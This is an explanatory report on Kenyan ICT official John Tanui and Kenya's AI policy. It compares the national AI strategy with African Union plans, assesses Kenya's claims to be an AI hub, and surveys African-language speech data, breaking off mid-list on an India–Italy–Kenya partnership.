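# John Tanui and Kenya's place in African and international AI policy

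## Who is John Tanui, and who speaks for Kenya on AI?

John Kipchumba Tanui is a Kenyan engineer and civil servant who has headed the State Department for ICT (information and communications technology) and the Digital Economy since late 2022. His title is principal secretary, the top civil-service post in a Kenyan state department and one step below the minister, whom Kenyans call a cabinet secretary. His department handles national ICT policy, so he helps explain what Kenya wants from artificial intelligence at launches, trade fairs and foreign conferences. Several others also speak for Kenya on AI. Some of them outrank him, and at least one has a clearer mandate to speak abroad.

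### The office and what it controls

Article 155 of Kenya's constitution puts a principal secretary in charge of administering each state department (Kenya Law Reform Commission, *155. Principal Secretaries*). The Public Service Commission recommends candidates, the president nominates one, and the National Assembly must approve the choice. The president can later move a principal secretary to another department. The job is administrative, but its holder owes it to the president and so has little reason to contradict the government in public.

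*Top Management*, a page by Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, calls the principal secretary of Tanui's sister department its "administrative head and accounting officer". An accounting officer answers to parliament for a department's money, so much of the work is routine. In November 2025, for example, Tanui (2025) presented spending priorities up to 2028/29 for a budget sector that combines ICT with energy and transport, in *Energy, Infrastructure and ICT Sector Report for the Medium-Term Expenditure Framework*. *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*, a November 2026 newspaper report by Kihaki, says AI has no line of its own in the national budget.

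Tanui's department is half of a ministry that an executive order split in October 2022, according to the ministry's *About the Ministry*. His half handles ICT and the digital economy, and the other handles broadcasting and telecommunications. The ministry's *About ICT and Digital Economy* lists many functions for his department, including data protection policy, the automation of government services, the national fibre-optic network and technical support for the rest of the state. The department oversees the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which is the privacy regulator, and the Konza Technopolis Development Authority, which is building a planned technology city outside Nairobi. A separate agency, the ICT Authority, does most of the day-to-day construction and standard-setting. Its *Building the institution behind Kenya's digital economy* lists its duties as enforcing technical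 standards across government and building the fibre backbone and the state's data centres.

That list of functions is a few years old, and departmental boundaries have since shifted slightly. The Eastleigh Voice's *Ruto abolishes delivery department, creates seven new State departments* describes an executive order, in force from June 2025, that treats the digital economy as a cross-cutting function of government. Several departments now share some of these cross-cutting functions. Tanui has meanwhile reorganised his own department into four directorates, including one for "Digital Economy and Emerging Technologies". Kilonzo reports in *State unveils sweeping reforms to embed digital systems in public service* that this directorate covers AI, along with software, outsourcing, electronics manufacturing and cloud services. The same reforms set up 48 ICT directorates across other ministries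 and agencies. They probably give Tanui's department more reach into the rest of government than the formal list suggests, though each of the 48 reports to the accounting officer of its own department, not to him.

According to the ministry's biography, Tanui trained as an electrical and communications engineer at Moi University and rose to deputy chief executive for Kenya at the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, where he was also responsible for Tanzania, Somalia and Djibouti. He then ran the Konza authority for more than seven years before taking the post.

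Tanui's nomination as principal secretary was public by 4 November 2022, when Kivuva (2022) welcomed it in *Congratulations Eng John Tanui on nomination as PS ICT*, a message to a mailing list for Kenya's technology-policy community. He still held the position on 12 October 2026, when Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy issued a press release about a speech he had given at a training college.

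### The other voices

William Kabogo, the cabinet secretary, is Tanui's political superior and has the authority to commit the ministry. He presided at the launch of Kenya's AI strategy in March 2025, with Tanui accompanying him. allAfrica's *Kenya: Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (2026) reports that he was also the public face of the July 2026 consultation on a draft policy for AI and other emerging technologies. That same month, the Cabinet created a standing committee on AI to drive the strategy and coordinate policy, according to *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy* (Whitehead, 2026). Principal secretaries such as Tanui have no seat in the Cabinet, so the committee puts the larger decisions on AI a level above him, however much of the drafting his department does.

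Stephen Isaboke runs the other half of the ministry. The Internet Governance Forum's *Motari Isaboke, Stephen* describes his mandate as national policy on telecommunications, broadcasting and the postal service. He and Tanui are equals, and their work overlaps when a digital programme needs a network. allAfrica's *Kenya: Govt, World Bank Review Progress of Kenya Digital Economy Acceleration Project* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they co-chaired a review with the World Bank of the project, which covers digital infrastructure, online services and skills.

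Philip Thigo, by contrast, is a diplomat whose post as Special Envoy on Technology exists to represent Kenya abroad. He also talks about AI at home, and more bluntly than Tanui tends to. On the Nairobi station Capital FM in August 2026, he named three concerns: the loss of human agency, the safety of children, and exclusion. He ranked the loss of agency first, warning that people were "outsourcing our lives and our brains", as quoted in allAfrica's *Kenya: Government Warns Against 'Outsourcing Our Brains' to AI* (2026). He added that Kenyans should examine how they use AI and stop dwelling on the country's high adoption rate. Three months earlier, slides under Tanui's name had used that rate as a selling point. The slides, *Kenya's perspective on AI, digital transformation and its role in driving development* (Tanui, 2026), cite a ranking that puts Kenya first in the world for ChatGPT use,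 at 42.1% of internet users aged 16 and over. The two positions are compatible, but quoting one man to represent the other's view would get the emphasis badly wrong.

Musalia Mudavadi, the Prime Cabinet Secretary, ranks above Kabogo. A 2023 executive order charged him with overseeing the delivery of government services, according to *President Ruto Creates Climate Change Department*, published by Kenya's presidency. President William Ruto also gave him the foreign ministry later that year. Mudavadi speaks on AI as a senior member of the government, not as a technology official. Mary Kerema works inside the ICT ministry, which gives her the authority to speak. Her title, ICT Secretary, is easy to confuse with "cabinet secretary" or "principal secretary", but it denotes a civil servant below Tanui's rank.

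Officials from other areas of government also speak about AI. allAfrica's *Kenya: AI to Drive Next Generation of Kenyan Enterprises, Says PS Mang'eni* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Susan Mang'eni, the principal secretary (PS) for small business, presented the national AI strategy as a way for firms to cut costs. A headline that begins "Kenya says" or "PS says" may refer to any of half a dozen people with different jobs.

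### The plans and processes they refer to

These officials often refer to the same few documents. The Kenya AI Strategy is the government's plan for AI from 2025 to 2030. It is not a law. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records it as adopted on 27 March 2025. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* lists the strategy's three pillars as digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation.

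The African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 member states, has two strategies relevant to AI. The earlier AU Digital Transformation Strategy covers digital development in general, from networks to skills. The AU Continental AI Strategy, of July 2024, sets out how member states might develop and govern AI. Neither binds Kenya as a treaty would. Officials sometimes cite the Digital Transformation Strategy where a listener might expect the Continental AI Strategy.

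Two United Nations processes matter. The Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among member states on digital cooperation, called for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. WSIS+20, which concluded in December 2025, was the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a pair of UN meetings in 2003 and 2005 that set shared goals for the spread of the internet.

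### How Tanui's public position developed

Tanui was talking about AI within his first year in office. At the Kenya Internet Governance Forum in June 2023, he called it a tool that was here to stay and complained that Africa did little in the industry beyond labelling data for other people's systems. He wanted Kenya to train its own data scientists and machine-learning engineers (Kirwa, 2023, *Tech stakeholders urged to collaborate to tackle challenges*).

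A fuller statement from Tanui followed on 16 November 2023, at a policy discussion on AI hosted by the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a forum for technology policy. Nusu Mwamanzi, the ministry's director of ICT research, policy and innovation, read it on his behalf, and KICTANet's *AI in Kenya* summarises it. Tanui acknowledged that Kenya had no stand-alone AI policy, strategy or regulatory framework and relied on existing laws, chiefly the Data Protection Act of 2019. He expected AI to improve health care, education and finance, but named as obstacles too little awareness, skill, data and infrastructure, along with unsettled ethical and legal questions. A task force was already reviewing the sector's policies, and he invited KICTANet and others to help write one for AI. The statement was fairly candid for an official address, and it is a useful baseline because it records in the department's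 own terms what Kenya lacked sixteen months before it had a strategy.

In March 2025, Tanui told reporters at the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's yearly fair in Barcelona, that an AI document was nearly ready. Press reports leave it unclear whether he meant a policy or a strategy. *Government to unveil AI draft policy in two months, says PS Tanui* (Vidija, 2025), an article in The Standard, refers to a draft policy but later describes the "2025-2030 draft strategy" as though the two were one. *Kenya to release first-ever National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy by May 2025* (Dealfish, 2025), a report from a minor website, quotes Tanui directly as expecting "the AI strategy within a month or two".

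Whether he kept his word depends on which document he meant. If he meant the strategy, he beat his deadline comfortably, since it was launched 24 days after the Standard's report. If he meant a separate policy settling how the state will regulate AI, he missed the deadline by a wide margin. TechAfrica News (2025) describes a meeting that November at which participants were still shaping the policy's core chapters, and Kabogo was consulting the public on a draft in July 2026. On 3 December 2026, Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's Digital Transformation Center Enters Phase II With Delivery as the Test*, set out the country's digital framework and named the AI strategy, a cloud policy, a law on technology cities and a new cybersecurity agency, but no AI policy. The direct quotation and the timing both suggest he meant the strategy, and the headline was most likely imprecise.

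In Barcelona Tanui also told The Standard why he wanted such a document: "The absence of clear guidelines has hindered our ability to govern AI effectively." He linked that gap to the risk of misuse. This repeated the 2023 admission, now as an argument for something the government was about to publish. At the launch his tone became more ambitious, and he presented Kenya as a leader in Africa and a voice in global AI governance.

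His appearances in 2026 were more domestic. In June he met the new principal secretary for basic education to discuss digital literacy in schools (Kibugi, 2026, *PS Tanui, Ololtuaa discuss digital learning in schools*). In October he gave the keynote at a partners' breakfast of the Rift Valley Technical Training Institute. According to the ministry's release, he urged colleges to build AI and other new technologies into vocational courses and asked employers to help design the curriculum.

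Skills are the one theme common to all these occasions, although the kind of skills has changed. In 2023 he wanted specialists who could move Africa up the AI industry. In October 2026 he was talking about making trainees employable, and AI was one item in a list. The difference doesn't show a change of conviction, since a college breakfast and an internet governance forum call for different speeches.

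### What kind of record this is

Most of what Tanui has said on AI reaches the public through other people. The ministry's October 2026 release paraphrases him without quoting him. KICTANet's account of his November 2023 remarks lists points from a speech that a colleague read aloud to open the meeting. At the policy meeting in November 2025, Emmanuel Kata, the ministry's secretary for cybersecurity, gave the keynote on Tanui's behalf. Tanui has also stood in for someone else. He spoke on ethical AI at a ministerial conference in Seoul in March 2024 in place of Eliud Owalo, then the cabinet secretary (Ranjan, 2024).

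The written sources need similar care. Tanui's May 2026 slides are mainly statistics, rankings and a timeline of government policies, with some material credited to the consultancy Genesis Analytics. Kilonzo's report on the department's reforms, published on a government site, has a sentence about drought relief in the middle of Tanui's remarks and attributes one quotation to "the CS" (cabinet secretary), a post Tanui does not hold. The newspaper pieces are short, and Kibugi's takes its quotations from Tanui's own post on X.

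A record like this is decent evidence of what the department wanted people to hear on a given day, but poor evidence of what Tanui himself believes, what he argued for inside government, or which sentences in the AI strategy are his. When a reporter quotes him directly, as in Barcelona, the words are at least his own, but he is still speaking as an official with a programme to promote.

In June 2023 Tanui spoke of using AI's potential while "minimising its risks". The opening remarks of November 2023 mentioned ethical, legal, social and economic harms, and in Barcelona he spoke of misuse, cybersecurity and international measures to keep AI in safe hands. Neither these statements nor the October 2026 release mentions severe or catastrophic risk, such as mass-casualty misuse or the loss of human control over advanced systems. But these are a handful of short texts for audiences who had come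 to hear about other things, so they cannot establish that he has never raised the subject or show how seriously he takes it.

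## What does Tanui claim for Kenya within Africa, and does the evidence support it?

Tanui made his largest claim for Kenya in the week it launched its AI strategy, when he said the strategy would make the country "a pacesetter in the global AI landscape", with a particular focus on Africa. Kenya's ICT Ministry published the statement in a press release, *ICT Ministry Set To Launch The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). He tied the plan to Kenya's reputation as the "Silicon Savannah", a popular name for the technology sector centred on Nairobi. He added that Kenya aimed to lead Africa by example, and that its plan aligned with the African Union's Digital Transformation Strategy in emphasising homegrown solutions for farming, health care and education.

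Tanui's wording was close to that of the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), which describes the country as "well positioned to provide leadership and set the pace" in applying AI to its own problems. But he extended the claim to the whole world.

Much of this describes an intention. Tanui said the strategy was "designed to position" Kenya as a pacesetter, which would be true even if Kenya never became one. As a statement of intent, the claim is hard to fault but not very informative. But he also relied on the claim that Kenya already has a lead to build on, and in 2026 he gave figures for it. Those figures can be checked, and so can the alignment with the AU.

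### Two African Union strategies

The African Union's Executive Council, where member states' ministers meet, endorsed the Digital Transformation Strategy in 2020. It adopted a separate plan for AI, the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), in Accra eight months before Kenya's launch. Tanui therefore cited the general plan when one specific to AI was available.

The slip matters less for the three sectors Tanui named, agriculture, education and health, than it does for governance. The AU's officials wrote the 2024 AI strategy to fit the 2020 plan and took from it the sectors where AI should spread first, including those three. But a country could probably follow the 2020 plan closely without writing any rules for AI, whereas the 2024 strategy puts AI governance at the top of its list of actions.

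The AU does have treaties on digital matters, such as the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, which came into force in June 2023. But in the AI strategy it only "calls upon" governments to act and leaves them to "domesticate" the plan through their own strategies. Governments face no penalty for ignoring it, so any pressure would come from comparison with other members, since the AU intends to publish an African AI readiness index and an online dashboard of members' progress.

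The strategy has five aims: to spread the benefits of AI, limit its risks, build infrastructure, data and skills, attract investment, and get African countries to cooperate with each other and with the rest of the world. Fifteen areas of action follow from these. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up governance, writing national strategies and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. Kenya's strategy also runs from 2025 to 2030.

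The AU makes five requests of its member states, and Kenya's strategy has something to offer on each.

| What the AU asks of member states | What the Kenyan strategy contains |
|---|---|
| A national AI strategy and ways of governing AI | The strategy itself, with a national AI policy to follow |
| A pool of AI talent, and policies that keep it in Africa | AI teaching at all levels of school, specialist courses, mentoring and placements |
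| AI as a national priority, with domestic money behind it | An innovation fund drawn from the National Research Fund, and incentives for pension funds to invest |
| Support for startups and young people's digital skills | Cloud credits, public data and access to data centres for 500 startups |
| Flexible rules for the safety and security of advanced AI | "Soft" regulation first, supervised trials of new systems, and a national AI risk and safety institute |

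The Kenyan strategy also matches the AU plan in structure. Its three pillars all fall under what the AU calls building capabilities, and its four supporting themes cover governance, talent, investment and ethics. So the documents support Tanui's claim of alignment, even with the AU plan he didn't mention. But this is a fairly weak test, because the AU's requests are general enough that almost any competent national AI plan written in 2025 would have met them.

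The Kenyan strategy does not commit Kenya to following the Continental AI Strategy. In its survey of the policy landscape, the Government of Kenya describes the continental strategy as a template for countries with no AI rules and an encouragement to align for those that have some. The nearest commitments are to align AI standards through regional and international cooperation, and to harmonise data, tax and cybersecurity laws within East Africa. The Kenyan strategy does not mention the Digital Transformation Strategy, the one Tanui cited, by name.

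A table of stakeholders in the same document is more telling. It sorts organisations by their interest in the strategy and their influence over it, and lists the AU among those with low interest and high influence, to "keep informed". Foreign development agencies, including those of Germany, Britain and Canada, are in the group that "must be involved". Kenya's own National Assembly is in the same group as the AU, so the table doesn't single out the AU, but it suggests that the drafters gave little thought to continental alignment.

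### Where leading goes beyond aligning

The AU asks every member to build capacity and share what it can, but Kenya's government has more competitive aims. Its stated vision is to be "a regional leader" in AI research, innovation and commercialisation, and it aims to become Africa's leading hub for developing AI models and a net exporter of AI technology. Within five years it wants three data centres capable of AI work and a national semiconductor plant making AI chips. It also wants to use at least 50 startup success stories to market Kenya to investors.

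These aims can coexist with the AU's. A hub in Nairobi that rented computing power to Ugandan and Tanzanian firms would serve both. The tension is over the concentration of investment. The African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025) describes a policy meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2025 at which Commissioner Lerato Mataboge complained that four countries (Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) had taken over 83% of the funding for African AI startups in the first quarter of that year. She wanted AI to shrink the digital divide and feared it was widening it. The same figure is evidence of success in Nairobi, but for the AU a Kenyan lead is partly a distribution problem, and "leading by example" would have to include how the other fifty countries benefit. Tanui's release doesn't identify any benefit to them beyond the example itself.

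The Kenyan strategy also gives no way to tell whether Kenya has become the leader. Most of its indicators are counts, such as the number of AI startups in operation, locally developed foundation models or semiconductors exported. Few have targets, and none compares Kenya with another African country, so the government could report progress on every indicator while Egypt or Rwanda moved further ahead.

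### The numbers behind the hub claim

Tanui makes his fullest case for Kenya's present position in his slides of May 2026. The slides have no event name or date on them, but they very probably come from Korea Green Innovation Days, an annual conference that the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2026), a World Bank fund, scheduled for 6 to 8 May in Sejong, South Korea. The fund's speaker biographies list him in a third-day session on "AI and Global Development", which fits the title of the slides. He was in South Korea at the time. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that he met Ryu Je-myeong, a South Korean vice minister, on 7 May to discuss cooperation on AI, and that Ryu called Kenya Africa's "Silicon Savannah".

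The strongest figure in the slides is for venture capital. Kenyan startups raised about $640 million in 2024, more than those of any other African country, according to a round-up by the newsletter *Africa: The Big Deal*. That is evidence of a commercial lead, but it covers startups of every kind, and the slides have no separate figure for AI. Mataboge's 83% figure does concern AI, but it puts Kenya in the leading group without showing that Kenya comes first.

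More than 80% of venture funding for Kenyan startups comes from international investors. Tanui presents this as a sign of confidence, and it is, since foreign funds could invest elsewhere. But it also leaves startups dependent on decisions made abroad, which could shrink that funding quickly. If the share held for 2024, Kenyan investors supplied less than $130 million of that year's $640 million.

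Kenya ranks eighth in Africa in the Government AI Readiness Index, which the consultancy Oxford Insights compiles from 40 indicators for 188 countries. On a separate index of AI talent covering 54 African countries, it ranks fourth, behind South Africa, Tunisia and Egypt. Eighth place fits poorly with Kenya's description of itself as a pacesetter, but the index measures how ready a government is to use AI in public services, which is different from how good a country is at building it. The slides also date the assessment to the end of 2024, three months before Kenya had a national AI strategy. Because the index scores whether a country has one, the ranking probably understates Kenya's current position a little.

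Earlier editions give similar results. The African Union cites the 2023 index as placing Mauritius first in Africa, followed by South Africa, Rwanda, Senegal and Benin. The Government of Kenya cites a more favourable result from the same index, in which Kenya scored 48.8% for innovation capacity against an average of 32.93% for sub-Saharan Africa. But the government is a bit careless with the index. It gives a score of 40.19% once for infrastructure and again for the government's readiness, and at least one of those is presumably a mistake.

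Kenya's first place in the world for ChatGPT use is a measure of how much Kenyans use an American product. It shows that Kenyans are quick to take up AI, which should help local firms find customers, but it doesn't measure Kenya's ability to make AI. Only about 41% of Kenyans were online in early 2024, so the slides' figure of 42% of internet users using ChatGPT works out at very roughly one Kenyan in six. The government's own strategy includes an indicator that compares the share of the population using local AI products with the share using foreign ones, and heavy ChatGPT use would count against Kenya on that indicator.

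### Data centres and computing power

Kenya's position falls furthest short of its ambition in compute, the processors and data centres that train and run AI models. Data centre capacity is usually measured by the electrical power a centre can draw. Tanui's slides put Kenya's existing capacity at under 20 megawatts across more than ten commercial sites.

The slides give two figures for planned capacity. One slide lists announced projects of up to 150 megawatts by 2028, and another lists more than 160 megawatts announced in the past year. Both could be right if some projects will open after 2028, but the slides include no explanation for the difference. Either figure would mean at least a sevenfold increase, but both count only announced projects. Fourteen months after the government promised three AI-capable data centres, its principal secretary was still reporting less than 20 megawatts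 of existing capacity.

The strategy lists insufficient computing power, unreliable networks and inconsistent supplies of electricity and water as obstacles to using AI at scale, particularly large language models. It also cites two advantages: geothermal energy, which gives Kenya a cleaner power supply for data centres than many rivals have, and a $1 billion commitment from Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 that includes green infrastructure and local language models. Kenya has a decent case as a future site for data centres, but calling it a "hub" in 2026 overstates its current position.

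For now, African developers get a good deal of their computing power as grants from abroad. In February 2026 the governments of Kenya and Italy and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) held the Nairobi AI Forum. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that the organisers announced 1.5 million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, from the Italian supercomputing consortium Cineca for 130 innovators across Africa. Kabogo attended and Thigo spoke, but the report does not mention Tanui.

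The total sounds enormous, so it helps to divide it up:

- 1,500,000 hours ÷ 130 innovators ≈ 11,500 hours each
- 11,500 hours ÷ 24 ≈ 480 days, or about 16 months

An equal share therefore comes to one processor running day and night for about 16 months, or 16 processors for a month. That is useful to a small company adapting an existing model to a local language or to crop data, but far too little to train a large model from scratch. The whole award, which was for the entire continent, equals about 170 processors running for a year.

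The forum still shows that governments and funders want to hold such meetings in Nairobi. More than 500 people came, and the organisers began designing a programme with the African Development Bank that they hope will raise up to $10 billion for AI in Africa. Hosting these meetings is a form of leadership, and perhaps the one Kenya can most easily claim today, but an Italian institution owned the processors behind the forum's headline award.

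### Foreign money, rival hubs and the missing law

The European Union and Germany's development ministry helped finance the strategy that is meant to make Kenya a leader. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry were also partners. Tanui thanked all of them in the acknowledgements he signed. Four of the working group's 24 members came from GIZ, the German development agency, compared with three from Kenya's ICT ministry.

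There is little sign that the donors dictated the strategy's contents. The ministry held seven of the eight seats on the steering committee, a professor at the University of Nairobi was the lead consultant, and most of the other contributors worked for Kenyan companies, universities and law firms. According to the document, the ministry alone is responsible for its contents. Outside money for writing a plan is normal in this field, and the AU had technical help from UNESCO with its own strategy.

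Funding the work is the more serious problem, and the Government of Kenya concedes it. Its strategy describes Kenyan AI as heavily dependent on money and other help from international bodies and private firms, and warns that this could reduce its autonomy. The strategy also lists the lack of state-funded AI research as a critical gap. The government intends to respond with the planned innovation fund, and with tax breaks and special economic zones to attract private capital, but so far this is mostly a plan. Kihaki reported in November 2026 that AI still had no line of its own in the national budget, although the AU had specifically asked its members to mobilise domestic resources.

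Kenya's rivals make the same claims for themselves. Rwanda's AI policy, which the Kenyan strategy quotes, aims to make that country a "leading African Innovation Hub", and Kigali hosted a continental AI summit within days of the Kenyan strategy's launch. The AU cites a count of more than 2,400 African organisations working on AI, of which South Africa has 726, the most of any country. Kenya has followed other African countries in AI policy. Mauritius published its AI strategy in 2018, and when the AU adopted its plan in 2024 it named six countries with stand-alone strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. It listed Kenya among those still handling AI together with technologies such as blockchain. Coming later did let Kenya's drafters study the Egyptian, Mauritian and Rwandan documents.

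The last objection is that Kenya has no law on AI. The government acknowledged this in March 2025, and none appears to have passed since. Ngugi's December 2026 overview of the country's digital framework mentions no such law, and the separate AI policy was still a draft in July.

The government can reply that it chose this order. Its strategy calls for soft regulation first and an AI act later, "as AI matures in Kenya", with the Data Protection Act and the cybercrime law covering some AI issues in the meantime. Participants in its focus groups had warned that heavy rules could stifle small companies. The AU similarly advises members to enforce and amend existing laws before working out what is missing, so Kenya isn't out of step with the continent in lacking an AI act. The unfinished policy is harder to excuse, because the AU set aside 2025 and 2026 for putting governance frameworks in place,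 and that phase ends this year.

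## What does Tanui ask for when he calls for African needs and data to count?

Tanui's clearest request is for Kenya to have a say when governments make rules on AI. In the March 2025 statement that Kenya's ICT Ministry published before the strategy's launch, he called the country a voice in AI governance "championing the needs of the Global South" (a loose diplomatic term for Africa, Latin America and much of Asia), but he didn't list those needs.

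He did name two channels, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecoms agency), where he said Kenya had contributed to discussions on AI ethics, and the German-Kenya Digital Dialogue. Neither gives Kenya much leverage over the companies that build large models. Germany is worth talking to because it helps make EU law, but it also helped pay for Kenya's strategy, and a conversation with a donor is an odd place to represent the Global South.

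Tanui's phrase "homegrown solutions" is also ambiguous. His examples were precision farming and AI-driven diagnosis, and either could mean a Kenyan model or a Kenyan app built on an American one. In the same statement he praised a centre for public-sector AI skills that the government had developed with Microsoft and the UN Development Programme, so he evidently doesn't want to exclude foreign suppliers.

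His most specific remarks on data came in May 2024, when Africa's data protection authorities met in Nairobi. According to ODPC's *Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information, Communications and Digital Economy Mr. Eliud Owalo*, an account by Kenya's privacy regulator, Tanui wanted partnerships with like-minded countries to let data cross borders under high standards of protection. He suggested "adequacy decisions", in which one jurisdiction formally accepts that another protects personal data about as well as it does. Companies can then move data between the two with less paperwork. A week earlier, an official had read out a statement in which Tanui presented the conference as a showcase for Kenya's "unwavering dedication to data protection" (Pulse Kenya (2024)).

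Owalo, then the cabinet secretary, made the conference's call for digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the data and systems it depends on. Tanui talked about how data could leave Kenya safely. The two positions are compatible, but their emphases are quite different.

There is no known direct statement by Tanui on African languages or African-language datasets. The closest are his 2023 remarks on missing data and data labelling, though he may well have said more elsewhere.

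### Three demands that can come apart

Calls like Tanui's often conflate a seat in the forums where governments make rules, the use of African data in models, and African control over that data. A country can get any one of these without the others.

Representation in AI policy, software that works in Kenyan languages and control over data are separate goals, and Kenya could achieve one without the others. It could sit on every UN panel on AI while speech software still failed to recognize Kikuyu. A foreign company could fix that software by training it on a public dataset, without asking anyone in Nairobi. If Kenya kept every recording of Dholuo on a restricted server, Dholuo speakers would control their data but still have no software that recognized their speech.

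Tanui openly asks for an African seat in AI policy talks. He probably also wants models trained on African data, since homegrown tools for farmers would need it. On control of that data, his 2024 remarks cover only privacy. Privacy law protects the person whose voice is in a recording, but it gives the speakers of a language no collective claim on what a company earns from such recordings.

Kenya has only partial control over its data. Asked in November 2026 whether the country had enough control over data held by foreign companies, Immaculate Kassait, the outgoing data commissioner, answered "a yes and no". allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports that she considered Kenya's policies sound but thought its dependence on foreign technology weakened its negotiating position. Njaaga's *Tech firms launch country first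 sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data* describes a Kenyan alternative to sending sensitive files to servers thousands of kilometres away. Storing data locally may help a little, but it doesn't determine who may train a model on it.

### Why scarce data makes a model worse

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text and being corrected slightly after each mistake. A word that appears in a million sentences leads to about a million corrections, but a Maasai word that appears in a dozen leads to only about twelve, so the model stays poor at predicting it.

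Tokenisation, dialects and inconsistent spelling make the shortage worse. Before training, software called a tokeniser cuts text into common fragments. Developers usually build tokenisers from text dominated by English and other large languages, so the tokenisers tend to split African words into many short pieces that carry little meaning. Dialects and inconsistent spelling also spread the few available examples across different forms. Gatere (2026), in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, found the Kikuyu letters ĩ and ũ corrupted into several other characters in his training data. A model can treat each variant as a different word.

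Speech recognition needs recordings paired with accurate transcripts, which are scarcer still. The model has to learn which sounds match which letters, across many voices and with background noise. Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) point out in *AfriVoices-KE* that some of the existing African speech data consists of Bible readings, which contain few of the words people use to talk about fertiliser or mobile money. More than 50 of Kenya's 60-odd languages have no public digital resources, so developers can't even measure how badly their models do in them.

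The underlying cause is as much political as technical. In *African languages for AI*, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025) blame decades of policy that favoured colonial languages in schools, media and government, which left less African-language material to collect.

More data helps, at least up to a point. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's Whisper speech model on increasing amounts of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. They measured its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

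| Hours of Kinyarwanda speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 47.6% |
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 9.8% |
| about 1,400 | 7.1% |

Most of the gain came in the first 50 hours of recordings, an amount that is feasible to collect for many languages. But these recordings were clean, with one speaker at a time, and other languages have proved harder. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), error in Akan, a Ghanaian language, fell from 45.6% to 30% at 50 hours and then stopped falling. Akera and colleagues' own Kikuyu model had a median error of 26.3% after 270 hours. They traced 38.6% of its worst failures to poor reference transcripts, so the transcribers may have made some of the errors counted against the model.

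### African Next Voices

African Next Voices is the largest attempt so far to fill this gap. Researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have recorded speech in 17 languages, funded mostly by the Gates Foundation and partly by Meta. The Kenyan team, led from Maseno University, says the Gates Foundation provided its whole budget. The project's leaders don't list the Kenyan government among its funders.

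The Kenyan team collected 3,005 hours of speech from 4,677 people in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. The South African team recorded about 3,000 hours in seven languages (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, *Swivuriso*, 2025).

In Kenya, local organisers recruited speakers, who recorded themselves on a phone app. In about a fifth of the material, speakers read sentences aloud. In the rest, they answer a question or describe a picture for up to 90 seconds, which captures pauses, dialect and switching between languages mid-sentence. The app checked for noise, reviewers rejected bad recordings, and native speakers transcribed the spontaneous speech. The team planned for 40% of the data to be about farming and food.

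Most contributors were well educated, which is a weakness in a project aimed at farmers. About 64% had been to college or university, and only 2.6% had stopped at primary school. The app also ran badly on older budget phones. The recordings are most likely to miss people with little schooling, who stand to gain most from software they can talk to.

Wanzare and colleagues don't report any gain in performance, so the evidence has to come from people who have used the data, mainly Microsoft. Microsoft's *paza-Phi-4-multimodal-instruct*, the documentation for a speech model covering Swahili and the five languages above, lists the Kenyan recordings among the model's training data. The company reports improvement in all six languages, with larger gains where it had more data.

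*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, gives figures for 39 African languages. The model's median character error rate (the same measure, counted in letters) fell from 0.85 to 0.46 after the extra training. A similarly adapted version of Whisper improved from 0.74 to 0.62. These gains are real, but they are weak evidence of how much the Kenyan recordings helped, because Microsoft also used other data and had not trained the model for 33 of the 39 languages. The improved model's median word error rate was still 0.96, so it is close to useless in a typical language on the list.

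Meta's best model did far better on the same test, with a character error rate of 0.09 and a word error rate of 0.34, so the best speech recognition for African languages currently appears to come from a Californian company. Muchai and colleagues warn that some models may have seen the test recordings during training, but the gap is large.

Gatere's work better shows what a small developer can do with the data. He adapted an Nvidia model and reduced word error to 43% in Kikuyu and 34% in Dholuo on his own tests. After cleaning, he could use about 213 of the 754 hours of Kikuyu the project collected, and about 244 of the 723 hours of Dholuo. He lost some of the data because he limited clip length, and some because transcripts were missing; the project had transcribed only 60% of its spontaneous Dholuo. The headline figure of 3,000 hours therefore overstates what a developer can use straight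 away.

### What governments have promised

The Kenyan and AU strategies are both strongest on getting African data into use. Neither settles what Kikuyu speakers should receive when a company trains a model on their language. The local language models that Kenya's strategy describes as an advantage are part of the Microsoft and G42 investment.

The most concrete government plan for African-language AI is a partnership that India, Italy and Kenya announced at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. They intend to spread voice-based AI in farming, health, education, livelihoods and public services, especially where internet connections are poor. Kenya's ICT Ministry's *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026) sets out the contributions:

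- India brings technical expertise and "digital public goods", meaning software and data that anyone can reuse.
- Italy brings industrial partners and shared resources such as computing power, through an AI hub it runs with the UN Development Programme.
- Kenya brings its "on-the-ground ecosystem" and its leadership in Africa.

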